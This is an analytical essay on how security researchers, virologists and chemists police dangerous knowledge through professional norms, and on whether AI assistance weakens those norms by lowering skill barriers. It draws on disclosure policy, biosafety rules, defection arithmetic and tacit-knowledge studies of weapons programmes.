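# Professional norms that relied on scarce expertise, and what AI does to them

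## How security researchers, virologists and chemists police themselves

A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of an occupation expect of one another and enforce mainly through reputation, not law. In a few fields these norms also matter to outsiders, because members know how to do things that could hurt many people. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a phone's operating system could use it to break into phones. Research on how a virus spreads can help people design vaccines, but it can also reveal which changes would make the virus spread faster. Much of what a chemist knows about making pesticides also applies to making nerve agents. Biologists call research that can be used for both good and harm dual-use research.

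Both professional norms and a skill barrier have always limited the misuse of this knowledge. The skill barrier is the training and experience a person needs before they can do a dangerous task at all. Some of that comes from books and lectures. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing, such as the feel for when a cell culture has started to go wrong. In virology and chemistry especially, most people who acquired these skills did so inside a profession, under teachers who also taught them the rules. That makes it hard to tell how much of the safety record is due to the rules and how much to the skill barrier.

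AI has made the question urgent because a system that can explain a method, find the mistake in a failed attempt or write the code outright may let people who never joined the profession do work that once required its expertise. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Whether uplift threatens the norms depends partly on who enforces them and what a person loses by breaking them, and the three fields have little in common on either point.

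### Security research

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of one. The main norm among security researchers is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has brokered such disclosures since it opened in 1988.

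CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lays out the usual order of the process. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project behind the product. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is compared with everything else in the queue. Developers then write and test a fix, usually a software patch, and the finder confirms that it works. Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo. Once the fix is ready, the vendor and the finder publish an advisory, and everyone who runs the product has to install the patch. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in if the vendor does not answer, the two sides fall out, or the flaw affects many companies' products.

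The embargo is fragile for two reasons. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as more parties join a case and as the secrecy lasts longer. Someone else may also find the same vulnerability independently, which is called rediscovery. "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too," CERT/CC observes. So an embargo protects users only to the extent that few other people can find the same flaw or are looking for it.

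Keeping a vulnerability secret also takes away the vendor's reason to fix it quickly. Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding vulnerabilities in widely used products. The team responded by giving vendors 90 days from the day of the report to release a fix. From 2021, if a fix came out in time, Project Zero held back the technical details for another 30 days so that users could install it. A vendor that was nearly done could get 14 extra days. Otherwise, the team published the details even if there was no fix.

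Google (2015) adopted the same 90-day deadline for the whole company and described it as "middle-of-the-road"; another programme allowed 120 days. Nobody can impose the deadline on independent researchers, but Tom's Hardware reported in *Google Project Zero Tests New Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2020) that most of them either coordinated publication with the vendor or gave it at least 90 days. Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that Project Zero will shorten its own deadline from February 2027 because of AI.

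By July 2025, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 vulnerabilities, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them by the deadline. Google had granted extensions in only ten cases, one of them for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of flaws in processor design. The norm probably works less well for others, such as an unknown researcher writing to a small firm. Project Zero is a well-funded team at one of the world's largest companies, and it acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline.

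The team also defends publishing flaws that nobody has fixed. It argues that turning a typical report into a working attack takes substantial further research, and that an attacker with the skill to do that could usually have built a similar attack without the report, so publishing gives attackers little help. This argument relies on the skill barrier, and it works as long as the people able to use a bug report don't need one.

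No authority licenses security researchers or strikes them off, but professional bodies do publish ethical codes. FIRST, an association of incident response teams with 539 member organisations in 2020 (Dark Reading, *FIRST Announces Cyber Response Ethical Guidelines*), includes coordinated disclosure among its members' duties. CERT/CC's *Ethical Considerations* presents that duty alongside the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, whose members agree to avoid harm. These codes are closer to advice than to discipline, and people who need one another's cooperation do most of the policing.

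Makers of Linux-based operating systems, for example, share early notice of security flaws on two private mailing lists. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules. An embargo may last at most 14 days, and preferably less than seven. Members may use what they learn only to get the flaw fixed and, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. They may share it only with colleagues who need it for that work. A member who leaks must tell the reporter and the list at once, then investigate and explain what went wrong. To join, a distributor needs at least a year's public record of prompt fixes and a trusted person to vouch for its representative, and the wider community discusses the application publicly. A distributor known for leaking would struggle to find anyone to vouch for it.

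Throughout security research, the penalty a researcher risks by publishing too soon is roughly the loss of goodwill among vendors, colleagues and future employers. CERT/CC advises that rewarding good behaviour usually works better than trying to punish bad behaviour.

The law mostly doesn't govern how researchers disclose flaws. Hacking laws punish people for breaking into systems, and they can apply even to researchers who meant well and followed the disclosure norm. Disclosure guidelines that CPO Magazine described therefore advise organisations to offer a "safe harbor", a promise that researchers acting in good faith will not face action under those laws. But someone who finds a flaw in their own copy of a program and publishes it the same afternoon has usually broken only the norm.

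### Virology

Virologists' rules descend from a scare about bacteria. In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join DNA from different organisms in a test tube, producing recombinant DNA. Other scientists worried that a common laboratory bacterium carrying the wrong genes might spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter calling for a pause in some of this work. The pause was voluntary and, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, widely accepted. The technique was new and few laboratories had it, which presumably helped.

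Scientists from around the world then met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. They had to decide whether to end the pause, and on what terms. The organisers concluded in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that most of the work should go ahead on two principles: scientists had to build containment into the design of an experiment, and the strength of the containment had to match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

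Berg and colleagues sorted experiments into four levels of risk. The lowest level called only for ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. The highest called for air locks, negative air pressure and a shower on the way out. They added biological barriers to these physical ones by using bacteria and carrier DNA with little capacity to survive outside the laboratory. They said some experiments should wait, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

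The Asilomar statement had no legal force. The organisers urged individual scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes. It dealt with accidents, such as organisms escaping or laboratory workers falling ill, and did not address deliberate misuse, which limits its value as a model for every dangerous technology. The organisers expected laboratories with little experience to take up the technique, and they wanted courses to train the newcomers because they worried that untrained people would make mistakes.

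Funding conditions made the norm enforceable. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, modelled its guidelines on the Asilomar rules, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, any organisation that takes NIH support for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research, whoever funds it. Each organisation must have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments and checks that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post the committee's minutes on a public website.

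Under the current rules, as summarised by NIH (2026), an institution must report significant violations and accidents within thirty days, and some exposures immediately. If it fails to comply, NIH can suspend or end the award, or require advance approval of every further project. Other funders and local ordinances sometimes impose the same guidelines, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Federal Regulations*. Federal regulations also govern the possession, use and transfer of "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. These regulations apply to a laboratory whether or not it takes NIH money.

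The guidelines still reflect the concerns of 1975. They cover recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA, so work on an unmodified virus falls outside them, however dangerous the virus. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy covering biohazards in general, including natural human pathogens. Under the draft, each committee would have at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution, and nobody could take part in approving their own project. Organisations with no NIH funding could still ignore the policy, though NIH would encourage them to follow it.

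Corn, a security practitioner who sat on a campus biosafety committee, writes in *What can cybersecurity learn from biosecurity?* that it was startling how seriously the scientists took their protocols, something "you really never see" in security. This is one person's impression of one campus, but it fits the incentives, since a biosafety committee can refuse to approve a project and no one has that power over a person looking for bugs at home.

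Virologists also have to judge whether some experiments should be done at all, which containment rules don't address, and how much to publish afterwards. The hardest cases come from gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts, often to learn how it might evolve naturally. Scientists, funders and journal editors long shared these decisions, with federal review for some projects.

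In July 2026 the US government took over much of virologists' initial decision about which experiments to pursue. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for work that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. It replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research, according to ASPR (2026), the preparedness office of the US health department. Lead scientists must now attest in writing whether their proposals meet the definition of barred research. If funded work later meets it, they must stop and report within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose the grant and be ineligible for federal life-science funds for up to five years.

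The policy is much softer on publication. It says journals "should consider" setting up review procedures and editors "could consider" reviewing certain manuscripts more strictly. Purely computational work is still allowed unless it involves foreign entities on a government list. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research for now, although institutions that take federal money must report it. Funding rules therefore largely determine which experiments researchers can run, but what journals print is still governed by professional norms. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

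### Chemistry

In chemistry, the treaty came before the professional code. Countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty from The Hague. According to the OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025), the treaty now has 193 members, and by 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The Convention binds governments, which must in turn make the forbidden acts crimes for the people under their jurisdiction.

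As the stockpiles dwindled, attention moved to preventing new weapons, and so to the people who would know how to make them. Germany proposed ethical guidelines to the treaty's members, according to OPCW's *March 2015 Ethical Codes Workshop Report*. Chemists discussed the idea in The Hague in March 2015 and again that September, at a meeting covered in OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines 2nd Workshop Report*. Experts from 24 countries worked out the final text.

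Several of the nine elements in the OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* are very general, such as that chemistry should benefit humankind and that research should meet high ethical standards. The element on accountability is more demanding. Chemists should protect chemicals, equipment and facilities against theft and report misuse, including misuse of scientific knowledge, to the authorities. Supervisors should also make sure that the people under them do no harm with what the laboratory holds. All this applies to anyone who has training in chemistry or handles chemicals, a far larger group than the few hundred people who might share a software embargo. Under another element, chemists should promote the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes; openness is the default, and the guidelines contain nothing like an embargo.

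Chemists also face no common penalty for ignoring the guidelines, which are meant to help other organisations write their own codes. Those codes range from statements in the spirit of the Hippocratic Oath to terms of employment that an employer can enforce. The OPCW stresses that the guidelines are "not a one-size-fits-all rulebook" and that a code can support the treaty without mentioning chemical weapons. A chemist who ignores a purely aspirational code may lose only the respect of colleagues, while one who ignores an employer's code may lose a job, and one who helps to make a weapon faces prosecution.

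Thirty scientists from 18 countries drew on the guidelines for a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics, as OPCW (2016) announced. The international chemistry union, IUPAC, endorsed them. A trade association speaking for more than 1,300 chemical distributors also endorsed them and saw an overlap with the industry's own Responsible Care programme, according to OPCW (2022). But an endorsement takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that a chemist who noticed something wrong would report a colleague.

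### Where the three differ

| | Security research | Virology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected conduct | Report flaws privately; publish after a fix or deadline | Match containment to risk; forgo or withhold some work | Prevent and report misuse; guard materials |
| Who watches | Peers, vendors, coordinators | Biosafety committees, funders, editors | Employers, supervisors, national authorities |
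| Cost of a violation | Trust and early access to information | Grants and eligibility for funding | Esteem or a job; prosecution for weapons work |
| Law behind the norm | Little, and partly a threat to researchers | Funding conditions; regulations on listed pathogens | A treaty and national criminal law |
| Where the danger lies | Information | Information and materials | Materials and information |

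The last row may matter most. An exploit is a file that anyone can copy for free, and a person who has one needs only a target. Security researchers' main defences are therefore secrecy and speed, and both depend on how many other people could find the same flaw. A virologist's methods can also be shared freely as text, but using them takes live material, equipment and practical skill. A would-be poisoner needs precursors, the chemicals used to make a drug, explosive or weapon, and a supplier can refuse to sell them even to a customer who knows exactly how to use them.

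AI may not affect the norms of all three professions in the same way, because some may have relied more on scarce skill than others. A norm binds people who care what their profession thinks of them. If the skill barrier kept nearly everyone else out, the norm may have needed to restrain only a small and unusually well-socialised group, so its good record would be poor evidence of what happens when the group grows. If materials, organisations or the difficulty of laboratory work were the main restraints, more widely available expertise changes less. Any replacement for norms that did rely on scarcity would have to work on people who have no professional reputation to lose.

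## The case that scarce skill held the norms up

If the skill barrier kept almost everyone out, the professions' rules were easy to uphold. A person who could do real damage with a virus had usually spent years learning how, which deterred most people with bad intentions. Those who got through joined a community that could monitor them, and because there were very few of them, there were few chances for one to misuse the skill. On this view, AI threatens all of these protections at once.

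### Training as a filter

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. He worries most about biology. Someone able to release a plague, he reasons, is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and so has little reason to murder strangers. The "disturbed loner" who might want to do it lacks the discipline or the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the expert's ability without changing the loner's motive.

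Long training could produce this pattern in two ways. It selects, because people who can't concentrate or get along with colleagues tend to drop out, and it socialises those who stay, who learn from their teachers what the profession won't tolerate. Only socialisation has much to do with professional norms. If selection explains most of the pattern, codes of conduct may matter less than they appear to, because the people who remain would have behaved well anyway. Amodei's worry holds either way, since AI could let a person skip the training.

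The filter has failed before. Amodei mentions Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. He also mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt adds Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist who joined Aum in 1987 and started its biological weapons programme three years later. Esvelt expects that a modern Kaczynski would train in virology. So the need for training probably screens out impulsive people better than committed ones. Amodei is surely right that skilled killers are rare, but nobody has measured the correlation he describes, and he says only that it "may" exist.

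Security research hardly has this filter. Nobody needs a degree or a place in a laboratory to learn to find bugs, so years of formal training can't have kept that field's norms in place.

### What a small community can see

Whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries hunted in every ocean, far from any court. They often had to settle who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had caught. *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (Ellickson, 1989) found that they had worked out clear rules without a trade association or government. Off Greenland, a whale belonged to a boat for as long as a line joined the two. Sperm whales swam faster and fought harder, and crews who hunted them tended to let whoever harpooned a whale first keep the claim while they stayed in pursuit. When disputes did reach court, British and American judges accepted whatever custom the whalers could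 prove.

Robert Ellickson, a legal scholar, explains this by calling the whalers a close-knit group, meaning one whose members have continuing relationships that give each of them enough information and power to keep the others in line. Whaling captains came from a few small ports. Nantucket was home to more than half the New England fleet in 1774, and by 1812, 149 Nantucketers had commanded British whaling ships. Crews that met at sea would stop for hours to swap news and letters, so a captain who stole a whale could expect people at home to hear about it before he returned.

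Ellickson found much the same thing among cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California. Good neighbours there almost never went to court, even under severe provocation, according to *The Irrelevance of Law*, Reason's review of his book. Ellickson has less evidence about what happens when a group stops being close-knit. As American whaling declined and captains had less reason to expect to deal with one another again, they sued more often. He calls this a "scrap of evidence", which seems fair.

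The political economist Elinor Ostrom came to similar conclusions from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for a long time. P2P Foundation's *Elinor Ostrom’s Eight Commons Governance Design Principles* lists the features she found in them, including clear boundaries around who may use the resource, monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users, and graduated sanctions, which start small and get heavier. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), describes laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared pool, but took less when the experimenters let them talk to one another.

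The Linux distributors' private mailing lists, with their vouched-for members and rules on leaks, have many of the features Ostrom describes. A stranger working alone with a chatbot is much closer to the anonymous subjects in her experiments, because no colleague notices what the stranger is doing and the stranger has no standing in the group to lose.

One problem with applying this research to dangerous knowledge is that the norms protect different people. Ellickson hypothesizes that close-knit groups develop norms that benefit their own members. The whalers' rules settled who got a whale but did not protect whales. A virologist who gives up an experiment, however, mainly protects strangers. Virologists do share an interest in keeping public trust and avoiding regulation, which may be enough for the comparison to hold, but this interest is weaker than a fisherman's interest in next year's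 catch.

The other problem is that a close-knit group doesn't have to be tiny. Around 1846 the world's whaling fleets had more than 900 ships, and the norms held. A profession could probably grow much larger without losing control of its members, as long as newcomers met and gossiped with existing members. AI threatens this mechanism mainly because people can use it without joining any such group.

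### The arithmetic of defection

Small numbers would offer some protection even if training had no effect on character and nobody watched anybody. Suppose N people are each able to do something disastrous, and each has a probability p of doing it in a given year. Call that a defection. The chance that one person refrains is 1 − p. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one defection is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 100,000, the results look like this:

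| People able to do it | Chance of at least one defection in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 50,000 | 39% | 99% |

The people in the bottom row are no more likely to defect than those in the top row. To bring the yearly risk among 50,000 people back down to 0.5%, p would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million, making the average person a hundred times less likely to defect. A professional code seems unlikely to achieve that among people who have never read it.

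*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses the same arithmetic to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many individuals can end it. If E people have that power and each uses it with probability P in a given year, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E·y). Doubling the number of people with that power therefore lowers the chance of survival as much as doubling the number of years.

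The value of 1 in 100,000 is only an illustration, and a profession's record can't supply a much better one. If 500 experts go 40 years without a defection, that is 20,000 person-years of good behaviour. A record that clean would still turn up about one time in twenty if p were as high as 1 in 6,700, which would mean seven or eight defections a year among 50,000 people. The record also fits a p of 1 in 10 million, at which 50,000 people would produce one defection every 200 years.

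### Defectors who mean well

The defectors discussed so far want to do harm, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can have the same trouble when every member wants what is best for everyone. Suppose several scientists could each publish a risky result, and each estimates, with some error, whether publication would do more good than harm. If any one of them can publish alone, the decision falls to the most optimistic scientist, who is usually too optimistic. This problem gets worse as the group grows.

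In their model, the true value of the action is V*, and each person sees V* plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, a person will mistake a harmful action for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one of N people makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the same formula as for malicious defection, but p is now the probability of honest misjudgement, which is far more common than malice. Suppose an action has a true value of −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and among four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%. If 1 person in 100,000 were a malicious defector, it would take about 69,000 people to reach the same chance of having at least one.

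Only four governments are thought to have known in the late 1970s how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. A security researcher who releases details of an unfixed flaw to shame a slow vendor often reasons the same way.

Threats don't work well on people who believe they are doing right. Bostrom and colleagues instead recommend a "principle of conformity", under which such people compare notes, discount their own judgement, or defer to the group. The discount can be large. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero, but someone in a group of four should wait until it is above one standard deviation. The paper's examples of deference include the pause in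 recombinant DNA research before Asilomar and an agreement among scientific journals to screen papers for easily misused results.

Both of those remedies depended on knowing who was in the group. The biologists of 1974 could write to one another, and the journals could agree on a procedure. Nobody can bring together everyone who has gained a capability from a chatbot. Bostrom and colleagues offer one rule that needs no meeting, which is to act only if you think most of the people able to act would approve. A newcomer could follow it only after hearing of it and working out who those people are.

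The paper concedes that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg's leak, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, goes further and argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm. It adds that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. That seems right about nerve agents, since no well-meaning chemist is considering making one. It is less convincing about virus experiments or software flaws, where capable people sincerely disagree about whether publishing protects the public.

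### When one defection is enough

How much any of this matters depends on how much harm a single defection can do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the extreme case and asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, did try to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject. In Bostrom's scenario the attempt is hopeless, because few colleagues would listen unless Szilard explained the danger, and explaining it would spread the secret. Sooner or later any inventive science student could work it out.

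Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out secret plots, no authority can solve global problems by force, and human motives vary enormously. A few of the world's eight billion people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. As long as destruction takes rare skill, hardly any of them can carry it out.

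The same skill barrier can be high enough for one technology and far too low for another. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He doesn't claim such a technology exists, and he regards the hypothesis as an open question.

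Esvelt (2021) told the US Congress that, as far as anyone knew, no one had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands of people soon might. A year later he estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the skill to make a virus from published information. He started with the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates that the United States had awarded over 20 years, and assumed that at least three times as many people in neighbouring fields could do the same work. He then tripled the resulting 10,000 because the United States trains about a third of the world's such scientists.

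In Esvelt's account, tens of thousands of people already had the skill in 2022, but they didn't know of a virus that would cause a new pandemic. He objected to research programmes that aimed to find such viruses and publish their genomes. One publication could take N from zero to 30,000 in a day. This supports the arithmetic, but it fits poorly with the idea that scarce skill provided the protection. The skill was still spreading, though. Esvelt estimates that undergraduates can usually use a cutting-edge laboratory's advance about five years later, and high school students 12 or 13 years later.

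Other specialists give very different counts. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera had two of them estimate how many Americans could misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a policy research institute, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone. Michael Montague started from a larger pool but ended with 40 to 70, because he thought the work was harder and that few people could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough. Their estimates of N differ by a factor of about a hundred, so even at the same p of 1 in 100,000, Sharkey's range implies a yearly risk of 6% to 10% and Montague's implies less than a tenth of 1%.

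### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying together each person's chance of restraint is valid only if people decide independently, and often they don't. Aum's members, for example, acted together. If 50,000 people defected only in groups of five, with each person's p unchanged, the yearly chance of an incident would drop from 39% to about 10%, although a team might also be more likely to succeed. Imitation would instead raise p. Bostrom expects that the idea would occur to many more people after one successful attack.

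Giving everyone the same p is a worse simplification. Suppose 500 trained professionals each have a 1 in a million chance of defecting in a given year, and 49,500 newcomers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. The chance that at least one person defects that year is 39%. Making the professionals more ethical would barely help, because nearly all of the risk comes from people outside the profession. Even if no professional ever defected, the risk would still be 39%. But newcomers aren't necessarily more dangerous than professionals. Most people who ask an AI about chemistry are doing homework, and their average chance of defecting might be very low.

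The formula also counts every attempt as a success. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Aum and al-Qaeda both made "stupid mistakes" when they tried to develop biological weapons. If only one attempt in twenty worked, the yearly risk among 50,000 people would be 2.5% instead of 39%. The need for tacit knowledge might keep the success rate low however many people had the instructions. Moulange thinks AI could help with some of the mistakes on the public record. If so, it would raise the success rate as well as N.

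### Whether motive is scarcer than skill

Bioterrorism may be rare for reasons other than a shortage of skill. Since the 1980s only one bioterrorist attack has killed anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001, according to Olvera. The practitioners she interviewed think biological weapons are hard to make, but also that they are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects. A gun or a bomb is usually cheaper, quicker and more predictable, and AI makes bombings easier to plan too. If Sharkey is right that thousands of Americans could already misuse a viral genome, lack of motive explains the rarity of deadly attacks better than lack of ability does.

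Amodei calls a version of this the best objection to his view. A project that takes months may demand more patience than most disturbed people have, even with an AI guiding them. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks it would be reckless to depend on that. Terrorists with an ideology can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and a motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". Moulange similarly argues that low intent isn't zero intent. He cites Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, who told a Senate committee that classified records contain evidence of interest in using biological weapons, though outsiders can't check how much.

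The reply works if N, the number of people able to cause mass destruction, grows enough to offset the rarity of the motive. If ten million people could start a pandemic and 1 in 10 million would do it in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 63%. If the motive were a thousand times rarer, the chance would be about 0.1%. Bostrom assumes that a person picked at random has a "small but appreciable chance" of wanting mass destruction, so his argument depends almost entirely on how large an "appreciable" chance is. The higher rate would justify much more worry about N than the lower one, and no evidence available to the public decides between them.

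For security research the objection has much less force. Plenty of people want to break into computers, because there is money in it.

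## The case that hands-on know-how, organisations and materials did the work

The risk that someone will break professional norms is frightening only if AI can greatly increase the number of people able to do serious harm. Scholars who have studied weapons programmes doubt that it can. They describe groups that had detailed written instructions but still struggled for years because they lacked hands-on skill, a working team or the right materials. If a lack of written knowledge was never the main barrier, making that knowledge abundant should change less than people fear. It would also mean that professional norms were never the only safeguard against disastrous uses of dangerous knowledge.

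### What the bomb designers couldn't write down

The fullest version of the argument concerns nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of the bomb and on interviews with American designers. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they call knowledge explicit if people can put it into "words or symbols" and so record it in a document or computer file. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions.

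The physicists who started the American bomb project expected the design work to be easy. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought in 1942 that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The laboratory hired an entomologist because biologists were good at handling tiny samples.

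In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the bomb and a sketch with measurements. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They were excellent physicists and Stalin gave them top priority, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the bomb. Britain also tried to copy it, with scientists who had worked on the original. That too took longer than the wartime project, and the resulting bomb was noticeably different.

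These cases don't isolate the effect of know-how very well, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a better comparison. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, and their first two tests still failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore was deliberately trying new designs, so some failure was to be expected.

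Computers didn't remove the need for judgement either. By the 1980s nuclear weapon designers had programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these still left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it was within 25% of the measured yield. Only a few dozen Americans had enough experience to know when to trust the results, and Dennis says it took about ten years to train one. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if these people retired without successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and a later government would have to redo much of the original work.

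MacKenzie and Spinardi add the caveat that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Paper designs are easier still. In the Nth Country Experiment, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information, and they succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. He also points out that tacit knowledge can stop being tacit. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. So the need for tacit knowledge mostly delays programmes, and the delay shrinks as manufacturers build skills into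 equipment.

### Teams and places in biology

Living things add further difficulties because they die, mutate and respond to small changes in handling. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, Vogel criticised American intelligence analysts for concentrating on equipment and published information while neglecting the skill needed to use them. She cited research finding that commercial biotechnology innovations typically took 35 years to mature and become useful.

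Vogel's main example is a 2002 experiment in which virologists at Stony Brook, in New York, made poliovirus from commercially available materials. Their paper alarmed people who thought anyone could now follow it. Vogel found that success depended on a feel for when one of the ingredients was ready, which the team judged by its look and other sensory cues. People without that feel failed to repeat the work, even with the written protocol and free access to the materials.

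Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* extends the argument from laboratory work to the organisation. Her later book of the same name compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, and draws on interviews with people who worked in the two largest. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026) returns to one of the Soviet cases. A Russian institute that had developed an anthrax weapon sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff couldn't produce the weapon until the original scientists came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the local plant, conditions and expertise took three more years, and the result differed from the Russian original.

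Part of the explanation is that nobody at the institute had all the relevant knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes personal skill, some of it unconscious, from communal knowledge, which a team builds and tends to lose when its members separate. A stolen document contains neither kind, and a single scientist who defects brings only part of the knowledge needed.

Secrecy makes this worse. Reviewers of the book in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, describe how covert programmes choose people for loyalty, keep teams apart and discourage anyone from admitting a mistake. Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists, some Soviet scientists faked results, and South Africa's programme director used his almost complete freedom to enrich himself. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, argues that the states and groups that most want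 such weapons are the least likely to succeed, because they "routinely abuse the norms of scientific professionalism". On this account, norms such as honest reporting and open discussion help scientists make things work, so a programme that gives up these norms to stay hidden becomes less competent.

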